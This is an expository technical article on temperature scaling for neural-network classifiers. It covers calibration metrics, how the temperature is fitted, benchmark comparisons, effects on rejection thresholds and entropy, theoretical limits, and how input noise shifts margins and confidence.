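# Temperature Scaling under Input Noise and Off-Manifold Perturbations

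## Classifier confidence and how temperature scaling corrects it

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained classifier gives its answers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class, and the probability of the chosen class is often too high. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. An engineer picks the temperature after training, without changing the network, using labelled examples that the network did not train on.

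The correction matters wherever a system acts on the probability as well as the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstruction-detection network has low confidence. If the network reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time, the car relies on the network when it should rely more on the other sensors.

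### From logits to confidence

The raw scores are the logits, one real number per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ enters as a divisor:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$, the temperature-scaled softmax gives the network's ordinary output. For example, if three classes have logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.936. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 3. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Here it is about 0.27 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ when all three classes are equally likely.

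At $T=2$ the same input has scaled logits (2, 0.5, 0) and probabilities of about 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The entropy rises to 0.75 nats. The first class is still the most probable, so the classifier's prediction and accuracy don't change. But the first class is now $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as probable as the second, down from $e^3 \approx 20$ times. As $T$ approaches infinity, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and as $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1.

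### Measuring calibration

Whether a confidence of 0.936 or 0.736 is correct depends on how often the network is right when its confidence is near that value. A classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. This condition applies only to the top class. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from full calibration, the stricter requirement that the whole vector of probabilities match the frequencies of the labels.

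The usual summary of the top-class condition is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 20 predictions. Ten have confidence 0.9, and eight of those are right. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and seven of those are right. If each group has its own bin, the upper bin is overconfident by 0.1 and the lower bin is underconfident by 0.1, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.10$. If all 20 predictions share one bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 15/20 = 0.75, so the ECE is zero. The same predictions can therefore look badly or perfectly calibrated depending on the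 bin edges.

A more serious limitation of the ECE is that it doesn't measure how well confidence distinguishes correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) points out that a classifier can score a perfect ECE by ignoring its input and always outputting the overall class frequencies. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but is the same for every prediction.

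Two other scores do penalise that classifier. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over examples. For the logits (4, 1, 0) at $T=1$, it is 0.07 if the first class is the true one and 3.07 if the second is. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability vector and the truth, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the same two cases it is 0.007 and 1.79. It can never exceed 2, but this bound also makes it insensitive to differences between small probabilities. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the log loss and almost nothing to the Brier score. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) lists as drawbacks the log loss's weight on tail probabilities and the Brier score's insensitivity to rare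 events.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. But each combines calibration and the ability to tell the classes apart into one number, so a poor Brier score alone does not show which of the two is at fault.

### Fitting the temperature

The fit minimises the log loss over $T$ and nothing else.

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 images and trained on 45,000.
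2. Run the finished network over them once and store each logit vector $z_i$ with its true label $y_i$.
3. Write the average log loss as a function of $\beta = 1/T$. For one example it is $-\beta z_{y} + \log \sum_k \exp(\beta z_k)$.
4. Find the $\beta$ at which the slope of the average loss is zero.
5. Set $T = 1/\beta$, and divide every later logit vector by it.

Step 4 is easy because the loss is convex in $\beta$, so every local minimum is a global one. For one example, the slope of the loss is $\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$, the average logit under the predicted probabilities minus the logit of the true class. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under those same probabilities, which is never negative. Berta and colleagues find where the slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) instead writes $T = e^\tau$,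 which keeps $T$ positive, and fits $\tau$ with a standard optimiser. Either way, the fit takes little computation; Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

As an example of the zero-slope condition, suppose 100 held-out inputs all have the logits (4, 1, 0), and the true class is the first for 74 of them, the second for 16 and the third for 10. The average true-class logit is $0.74 \times 4 + 0.16 \times 1 = 3.12$. At $T=1$, the average expected under the softmax probabilities is 3.79, which is too high because the network gives the first class a probability of 0.936 but is right on only 74% of the inputs. At $T=2$, the expected average is 3.11. The expected and actual averages are equal at $T \approx 1.98$, where the average log loss is 0.75, down from 0.95 at $T=1$.

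The supplement to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that, among all probability assignments whose average predicted logit equals the average true-class logit, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy. This equality holds for averages over the whole held-out set. It does not force confidence to equal accuracy in each bin, so how closely they match there must be measured.

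The fit can also have no solution. If the network gets every held-out example right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero. A small, easy held-out set is therefore a poor choice for fitting $T$.

### Origins and measured performance

Fitting a simple curve to a trained classifier's scores is older than modern neural networks. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, did this to get probabilities from support vector machines, two-class classifiers that output only a signed score $f$. Platt trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(Af+B))$, choosing $A$ and $B$ by maximum likelihood. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later proved that this fitting problem is also convex, and replaced Platt's original routine, which could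 overflow or stop short of the minimum. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $B = 0$ and $A = -1/T$, where $f$ is the difference between the two logits.

Guo and colleagues brought the one-parameter version to neural networks in 2017, after finding that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They offered a possible explanation, which they did not claim to have proved, that a large network can keep lowering its training loss by growing more confident even after it classifies nearly every training example correctly. During part of one of their CIFAR-100 training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss rose.

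They then compared several corrections on 19 combinations of dataset and network. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE, computed with 15 bins, in 18 of them. The table compares temperature scaling with matrix scaling on six of the combinations. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class.

| Dataset and network | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After matrix scaling |
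|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |
| 20 News (documents), averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Reuters (documents), averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, too many to estimate reliably from 5,000 images. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, so it could have improved on a single temperature. On these networks it mostly learned nearly equal multipliers, which is good evidence that the miscalibration was close to one-dimensional.

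Temperature scaling can lower the average calibration error while increasing the error in some bins. On a five-class film-review task, it cut the ECE from 6.71% to 2.56%, but the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin grew from 27.85% to 44.75%.

These figures are now out of date, and competing methods have improved. CalArena, a benchmark released by Berta and colleagues in May 2026, covers nearly 2,000 dataset-model pairs across tabular and image data. It ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score on test data. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell classes apart, but a correction applied after training cannot improve the latter, so any drop in the expected score must come from better calibration.

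By this measure, temperature scaling ranks near the middle on six of the seven benchmarks, between eighth and twelfth of 20 entries, one of which is the uncorrected model. It ranks third of ten on ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes rule out many of the more flexible methods. On the multiclass image benchmark, it lowers the Brier score by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.052 for the best method, structured matrix scaling. Structured matrix scaling fits the full matrix that failed in 2017, but adds penalties that depend on the number of classes and examples.

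The two studies disagree less than the rankings suggest. On the same image benchmark, temperature scaling reduces the ECE by 8.58 percentage points, compared with 8.87 for the leader and 8.52 for vector scaling. Temperature scaling fits only one number, but it still calibrates the confidence of the top class, which Guo and colleagues measured, nearly as well as methods that fit thousands. The newer methods gain more on the Brier score, probably because it also counts the probabilities of the other classes. Temperature scaling remains a common default, and in December 2025 the developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, made it a standard option and recommended it especially for multiclass problems.

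### Rejection, and the assumption behind the fit

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to answer. A rejection threshold is the confidence below which (or the entropy above which) the system declines and passes the input to a person or a fallback. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives the two standard measures of such a system, coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those it answers). In the earlier example of 20 predictions, a threshold of 0.8 gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%, compared with an error rate of 25% with no threshold. Changing the temperature can change whether the system answers an input. For example, the input with logits (4, 1, 0) passes the 0.8 threshold at $T=1$ but fails it at $T=2$.

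Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test examples come from the same distribution. Step 4 relies on this assumption because the fitted $T$ balances two averages over the held-out set, and that balance holds for later inputs only if they produce similar logits and the network is right about them equally often.

Noise can break this without changing any labels. A photograph of a dog with random speckle is still a photograph of a dog. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. Natural images lie near the data manifold, a low-dimensional set within the space of all possible pixel values. Independent noise on every pixel is an unusual kind of covariate shift because it pushes images off this manifold.

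Among 100 noisy images with the same logits as the earlier inputs, (4, 1, 0), the true classes might split 50, 30 and 20 instead of 74, 16 and 10. The system would still divide the logits by 1.98 and report a confidence of 0.74, but it would be right only half the time. The noisy images' needed temperature, the one that minimises their log loss, is about 4.8, which would lower the confidence to 0.51. Finding that value requires labels for the noisy images, which a system in use seldom has.

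## What a single temperature can and cannot change

Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order, so temperature scaling never changes the class predicted for an image, whether clean or noisy. It changes only how widely the probability spreads over the classes.

### The effect on one input

For any one input, a higher temperature means a higher entropy. Write $\beta = 1/T$ and $Z = \sum_k \exp(\beta z_k)$. Since $\log p_k = \beta z_k - \log Z$, the entropy is $H = \log Z - \beta \bar z$, where $\bar z = \sum_k p_k z_k$ is the average logit under the scaled probabilities. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\bar z$, and the derivative of $\bar z$ is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. Two terms then cancel:

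$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \bar z - \bar z - \beta \operatorname{Var}(z) = -\beta \operatorname{Var}(z) \le 0.$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that entropy rises with $T$ unless all the logits are equal. Raising $T$ lowers $\beta$, which increases the entropy.

The formula also gives the rate at which entropy rises, $\operatorname{Var}(z)/T^3$ per unit of $T$. For the logits (4, 1, 0) at $T=1$, the variance is 0.65, so raising $T$ by 0.1 adds about 0.065 nats. For the logits (20, 5, 0), the variance is about 0.00007, and the confidence is still 0.9994 at $T=2$. A temperature that substantially softens ordinary predictions can therefore leave a prediction with a very large margin almost unchanged.

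*Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) describes more exactly how the probability moves and calls the pattern homogenization. A change makes a probability vector more homogeneous if, for some cutoff, every class above the cutoff loses probability, no class at or below it loses any, and every class above it stays more probable than every class at or below it. With logits (4, 1, 0), raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the first class's probability from 0.936 to 0.736 and raises the other two. The gap between those two widens from 0.030 to 0.064, so scaling does not bring every pair of probabilities closer together.

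Homogenization guarantees that confidence doesn't rise and entropy doesn't fall. The proof breaks the change into small transfers from a more probable class to a less probable one, each of which raises the entropy as long as it moves no more than half the gap between their probabilities. Other corrections lack this guarantee. Qian and colleagues give the example of changing (0.59, 0.25, 0.15, 0.01) into (0.58, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01), which lowers the confidence slightly but also lowers the entropy, from 0.99 to 0.77. After that change, a system that rejects on low confidence would be more likely to reject the input, while one that rejects on high entropy would be less likely to.

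The same holds for nearly any reasonable measure of spread. Mattei and Loureiro use majorisation, an older notion from the theory of inequalities, which here means that raising the temperature never increases the total probability of the $m$ most probable classes, for any $m$. It follows that raising the temperature never lowers Shannon entropy or its common generalisations, and never raises the confidence.

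The result applies to each input separately and can fail for averages over inputs. Suppose a two-class network favours class 1 by a margin of 10 on one input and class 2 by a margin of 2 on another. The average probability of class 1 is 0.56 at $T=1$ and 0.63 at $T=2$. Both predictions become less certain at the higher temperature, but the predicted class proportions become more uneven.

A result in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* helps explain why one might use a single temperature. If a prediction has one most probable class and gives every class some probability, then among all distributions with a chosen entropy, the temperature-scaled one is the closest to the original. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from predicting one distribution when another is true. For instance, the nearest distribution to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) with an entropy of 0.9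 nats is about (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), given by $T \approx 2.7$.

The other result concerns corrections of the form $Wz + b$, with a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$, such as matrix scaling. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a correction preserves the predicted class for all logits, it must be temperature scaling, except that it may also add the same amount to every logit, which does not change the softmax output. A more flexible correction that preserves predictions must therefore be nonlinear, such as a curve applied to the logits or a temperature that depends on the input.

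### One equation for a whole dataset

The fit has one free number, so it can satisfy one equation. That equation is the zero-slope condition, which for $n$ fitting examples with true classes $y_i$ reads

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

The log loss of example $i$ is $\log Z_i - \beta z_{i,y_i}$, and the entropy of its predicted distribution is $\log Z_i - \beta \bar z_i$. The equation therefore holds exactly when the average log loss equals the average entropy, so at the fitted temperature the network's average uncertainty matches its average log loss.

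The clean and noisy images with logits (4, 1, 0) show that entropy can match log loss on clean images but not on noisy ones. At the fitted $T$ of 1.98, the clean images have an entropy and a log loss of 0.75 nats. The noisy images have the same logits, so the network's output can't distinguish them from the clean ones, and their entropy is also 0.75 nats, but their log loss is 1.16 nats.

Even on the fitting data, the equation constrains only an average. With two classes it reduces to

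$$\sum_i m_i\,(c_i - a_i) = 0,$$

where $m_i$ is the margin, $c_i$ the scaled confidence, and $a_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, and inputs with large margins count for more. Take 100 inputs with a margin of 4 and 100 with a margin of 1, and suppose the network is right on 93 of each. The fitted temperature is 1.02, which leaves the first group with a confidence of 0.98 and the second with 0.73. One group is overconfident by 5 points and the other underconfident by 20, and no other temperature would make both right.

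The choice of log loss also matters little here. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, expectation consistency, which picks the $T$ at which average confidence equals accuracy. This replaces one average with another and relies just as much on later inputs resembling the fitting data.

### With two classes, scaling renames the thresholds

Many systems care less about the exact confidence than about which inputs pass a threshold. For two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin $m$:

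$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m/T)}.$$

Take a threshold $t$ of at least 1/2. The condition $c > t$ is the same as $\exp(-m/T) < (1-t)/t$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-T$ gives

$$c > t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad m > T \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With two classes, a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts inputs with margins above 2.20 at $T=1$. At $T=2$ it accepts those with margins above 4.39, the same as a threshold of 0.988 at $T=1$. For any threshold at one temperature, there is a threshold at any other temperature that accepts the same inputs. An entropy threshold is also equivalent to a confidence threshold, because entropy is a decreasing function of confidence in the two-class case.

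With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve the trade-off between coverage and selective risk, however much it improves calibration. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, a single temperature cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 over 20 random splits of the data. It didn't change the ranking of items by confidence, so the risk-coverage curve stayed the same. Temperature scaling is still useful to an engineer who wants a threshold of 0.9 to correspond to 90% accuracy, provided the inputs resemble those used to fit the temperature.

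### With more classes, the ranking can change

It is tempting to carry this over to any number of classes, since $T$ acts on every input in the same way. But with three or more classes, the confidence depends on more than the margin. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) writes it as

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} \exp(-g_j/T)},$$

where $g_j$ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $j$, and the sum runs over all the other classes. Two inputs with the same confidence at $T=1$ can have quite different gaps, and $T$ then affects them differently.

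Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, work through an example with three images and four classes.

| Image | Probabilities at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=0.3$ | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

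At $T=1$ the order from most to least confident is A, B, C. At $T=0.3$ it is B, A, C, and at $T=3$ it is A, C, B. A system that could give an answer for only one of the three images would choose B at $T=0.3$ and A at the other two temperatures.

The two extremes of temperature explain the pattern. As $T$ falls towards zero, the nearest rival dominates the sum, so the ranking approaches a ranking by margin. Image B has the largest margin, because its top class is twice as probable as any other, while A has two classes nearly level. (At $T=0.1$, C overtakes A as well, and the order matches the margins exactly.) As $T$ grows, the confidence approaches

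$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - z_{\text{mean}}}{T}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average of all the logits. Image A does best on that measure because two of its classes are very improbable, and B does worst because all three of its rivals are still plausible.

It is less clear how often pairs of inputs change order in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* calls the affected inputs a vanishingly small subset because two inputs must satisfy an exact equality at the chosen temperature. This reasoning seems incomplete, since the equality holds only for pairs tied at that temperature, and a pair can change order if it ties anywhere between $T=1$ and the fitted value.

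The measurements suggest that temperature scaling has a small but real effect on how confidence ranks inputs. Kubaty and colleagues study networks that have several internal classifiers and stop computing once one of them is confident enough. They score each classifier by how well its confidence separates inputs where stopping is right from the rest. This score depends only on the ranking, so temperature scaling can change it only by re-ranking inputs. On CIFAR-100, scaling cut the average ECE from 0.21 to 0.02 and raised the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.83. On ImageNet, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.82 for one network and from 0.74 to 0.76 for another.

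Re-ranking also matters for recognising foreign inputs, meaning images that belong to none of the classes. Qian and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-100, fitted each correction on 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, and kept the other 2,000 for testing. They then mixed in 2,000 foreign images, either photographs of house numbers or of classrooms, and tried to pick them out by their high entropy. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random foreign image has a higher entropy than a random CIFAR-100 image. They repeated everything over 20 random splits.

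They compared temperature scaling with three versions of a correction that applies a smooth increasing function to the logits. The first version did not limit the function's slope. The second kept the slope below 1, which guarantees homogenization. The third kept the slope below $1/T$, the slope of temperature scaling, so that it flattens every prediction at least as much as the fitted temperature does.

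All four corrections greatly reduced the ECE on all five networks, and temperature scaling reduced it least. On foreign images the ranking was nearly reversed. Temperature scaling and the curve with slope below $1/T$ had the highest AUC, almost level with each other and above the uncorrected network in every case. The other two curves did clearly worse, and on one network the free curve did slightly worse than the uncorrected network.

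The entropies help explain this. Temperature scaling raised the average entropy of the house-number images by between 0.42 and 1.10 nats, depending on the network, and did not lower the entropy of any image. The free curve lowered it for nearly 60% of the images on two of the networks. The curve was fitted on CIFAR-100, where sharpening some predictions helped, and it sharpened predictions on the house-number images as well.

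Higher entropy doesn't by itself improve detection. The curve with slope below $1/T$ raised the entropy of foreign images slightly more than temperature scaling did, but its AUC was no better. Flattening helps only if it raises the entropy of foreign images above that of familiar ones, and a correction based on logits alone can do that only where the two kinds of image have differently shaped logits.

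### When no temperature is good enough

The failures so far come from applying one temperature to different inputs. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a stronger result. Under four premises, temperature scaling fails even on the distribution that the network trained on, and even if the engineer chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true label probabilities.

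1. **Many classes.** There are $k$ roughly equally common classes, and the number of training examples is much larger than $k$. The conclusion concerns what happens as $k$ grows.
2. **Overlapping supports.** The support of a class is the set of inputs that can carry its label. A fixed share of the classes each overlap with a few others, as a badly written digit might be a 3 or an 8. At least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of such a class lies in the overlap, and no class there is much denser than another.
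3. **Interpolation.** On every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than $\log k$, while the other logits stay within a constant of one another.
4. **Local regularity.** Around many of the training examples in the overlap, the logit of the labelled class changes little within a small ball.

Under these premises, the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the scaled ones is at least of order $(1-\alpha-1/k)\log k$. A uniform guess over all the classes has an error of order $\log k$, so when the overlap is substantial, the best temperature improves on guessing by at most a constant factor. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the overlap vanishes and the bound becomes trivial.

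Suppose there are 100 classes and an input lies in the overlap of classes A and B, each of which is correct half the time. A nearby training example has the label A, so by interpolation and regularity the network gives A a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. B should have probability 1/2 and the other 98 classes should have probability 0, but all 99 have the same logit, so they get the same probability at every $T$. The best choice is $T \approx 2.2$, which gives A a probability of 1/2 and B about 0.005. The KL divergence is then 2.30, compared with 3.91 for a uniform guess.

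This example shows two limits on the theorem's reach. First, the confidence of 1/2 is exactly right, so the ECE on such inputs would be zero. Only the probabilities of the other classes are wrong, and a simple rejection threshold on confidence doesn't use them. Second, the result depends heavily on the premise that the other logits lie close together. If the network had given B a logit of 8, then $T \approx 1.4$ would reduce the divergence to about 0.30. The theorem holds B's lead over the remaining classes constant as the number of classes grows, so the lead eventually stops mattering, but with 100 classes it matters a lot. Chidambaram and Ge do check the other half of the premise, that the largest logit is well above the rest. On the CIFAR-100 training data, the largest logit averaged 18.6 and the second largest 5.5, a gap well above $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

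A change to training can avoid the problem because it can change the logits of B separately from those of the unrelated classes. Chidambaram and Ge analyse Mixup, which trains the network on weighted blends of two examples and blends their labels with the same weights. Blends of A and B examples land throughout the overlap, so training on them leads the network to give both classes substantial probability there. For a version that blends $d+1$ examples when inputs have $d$ dimensions, they prove that the KL divergence stays below a constant however many classes there are and however much they overlap. The proof also assumes, among other things, wide spacing between classes that don't overlap and some limit on confidence away from the blends. Blending that many images is impractical, but they conjecture that two are enough for real networks.

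Their experiments are weaker support than the proof. For two overlapping clouds of points in 300 dimensions, they report that moving the clouds together raised the log loss from 0.26 to 4.30 with temperature scaling and from 0.19 to 0.82 with ordinary Mixup. But an infinite temperature gives each of two classes a probability of 1/2 and a log loss of 0.69. If the temperature minimised the loss on similar held-out data, the loss should be about 0.69 or lower, so the fit probably stopped far from its minimum. Their CIFAR-100 result without added label noise has the same problem, with a reported loss of 5.50 when a uniform guess would score 4.61.

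## What small additive noise does to margins, confidence and entropy

Noise on an image changes confidence and entropy only by changing the logits. Accuracy falls when the noise moves the margin enough to change the predicted label, but confidence depends on the size of the resulting margin. Noise can therefore greatly lower accuracy without lowering confidence.

### How noise moves the margin

Take two classes, and let $m(x)$ be the logit of the class predicted for the clean image $x$ minus the logit of the other class. To first order, adding noise $n$ gives

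$$m(x+n) \approx m(x) + g \cdot n,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $m$, the list of its slopes with respect to every pixel value. If the entries of $n$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$, then $g \cdot n$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2\sum_i g_i^2$. The shift therefore has standard deviation $s\lVert g\rVert$. If the sum $m + g\cdot n$ is negative, the label flips, and the noisy image's margin is the absolute value of that sum.

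This shift can be large even when the change in each pixel is too small to see. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose each slope has magnitude 1, so that taking one value from black to white would move the margin by 1. Noise with $s = 0.01$, about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels, then moves the margin by about 0.01 through each value. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, but their sum has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$.

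The probability of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s\lVert g\rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $D = m/\lVert g\rVert$ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Temperature scaling divides both the margin and its shift by $T$, so $T$ cancels. No choice of temperature makes a label more or less likely to survive the noise.

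Random noise is an inefficient way to reach the boundary because most of it points in directions that don't affect the margin. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that the length of Gaussian noise needed to flip a linear classifier's label is of order $\sqrt{d}$ times $D$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions. For the 224 × 224 image, a 1% chance of a flip requires $s = D/2.33$, which makes the noise vector about 167 times as long as the shortest path to the boundary. Noise of that length can still be hard to see because it is spread over 150,528 values.

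These formulas assume that the margin is linear over the range of the noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the link between random and worst-case noise to slightly curved boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) checks the linear prediction on trained networks. For a linear model, an error rate of 1% at $s = 0.1$ implies that the nearest error is about 0.23 away, and most test images lay close to the predicted relationship. This is good evidence about where labels flip, but it doesn't test how large the margin becomes on either side of the boundary, which determines confidence.

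The margin is also only a rough guide to $D$, because gradient length varies between images. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between an image's margin and its robustness to adversarial changes.

### How accuracy can fall while confidence stays the same

Suppose every clean input has a margin of 4, the fitted temperature is 2, and the accuracy equals the confidence, $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. Noise that shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 8 flips the predicted label with probability $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$. A flip makes right predictions wrong and wrong ones right, so the accuracy falls to $0.69 \times 0.88 + 0.31 \times 0.12 = 0.65$.

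The mean confidence, averaged over the noise, is still 0.88. Some shifts enlarge the margin and raise the confidence. Small shifts in the opposite direction lower both, but large ones carry the input well past the boundary, where the network predicts the other class with high confidence. The average margin rises from 4 to 7.2.

The table gives the same calculation for several noise levels, all at $T = 2$.

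| Standard deviation of the margin shift | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

Very weak noise does little harm, and confidence falls slightly more than accuracy. As the noise gets stronger, accuracy keeps falling while confidence levels off and then rises. Entropy is even more misleading, because at a noise standard deviation of 8 its mean has dropped by more than a quarter while the average log loss has risen from 0.37 to 1.17 nats. Mean entropy can fall while mean confidence stays the same because the noise spreads the margins out, and the many inputs with very large margins contribute almost no entropy.

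No single temperature suits both the clean and the noisy inputs. Lowering the mean confidence on the noisy inputs to 0.65 would require a temperature of about 11.2, close to the needed temperature of about 11.6. Either value would cut the confidence on clean inputs to 0.59, although the network is right on 88% of them, and would raise their entropy to 0.68 nats, almost the two-class maximum of 0.69.

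Besides linearity, the example assumes that every input has the same margin and gradient length, and that a flip is equally likely whether or not the clean prediction was right. Real data would not match the numbers exactly, but the most important assumption is that the average shift is zero.

### When noise shrinks the logits instead

Suppose instead that the noise also weakens the network's response, so that both the average margin and the random shift are a quarter as large. The clean class now leads by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is unchanged, so the label still flips 31% of the time and the accuracy is still 0.65. At $T = 2$, the mean confidence is now 0.69, close to the accuracy, so the old temperature is nearly right for the noisy inputs. The mean entropy at this temperature is 0.58 nats, up from 0.37 on clean inputs.

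Noise can also shrink margins enough to make the model underconfident. If it cut every margin to 1 with no random shift, no label would flip, so accuracy would stay at 0.88. Confidence at the original temperature of 2 would fall to 0.62, and the temperature needed for calibration would drop to 0.5.

Accuracy depends on the average margin relative to its random shift, while confidence depends on the size of both relative to $T$. The first-order expansion can't shrink the average margin, because its shift has mean zero. The second-order term averages $s^2/2$ times the sum of the margin's second derivatives. This average grows in proportion to $s^2$ and the random shift in proportion to $s$, so a systematic loss of margin should matter more as the noise gets stronger.

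Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured such shrinkage inside trained networks. They compared the size of each layer's response (its weights multiplied by its input) on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the response shrank as the noise increased. They attribute this to training, which fits each layer's weights to the few directions that the features of training images occupy. A noisy image's features lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of them.

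When the image provides less signal, the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the offsets alone produce roughly the class frequencies of the training data. In CIFAR-10 every class has a frequency of 0.1, and predicting those frequencies gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten classes. Predictions moved towards this kind of constant output on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text.

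Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring shrank the features, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, enlarged them and moved the predictions further from the constant. The network also predicted higher ages as this noise increased, and Kang and colleagues guess that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. If they are right, the effect of noise depends on whether it resembles something that the later layers respond to. Nobody can yet predict which kinds of noise will shrink a given network's logits.

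Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, added uniform noise to photographs and measured the entropy of three networks trained on ImageNet. Entropy roughly increased with the noise at first, but fell again at some of the higher noise levels. Under strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image a bottle.

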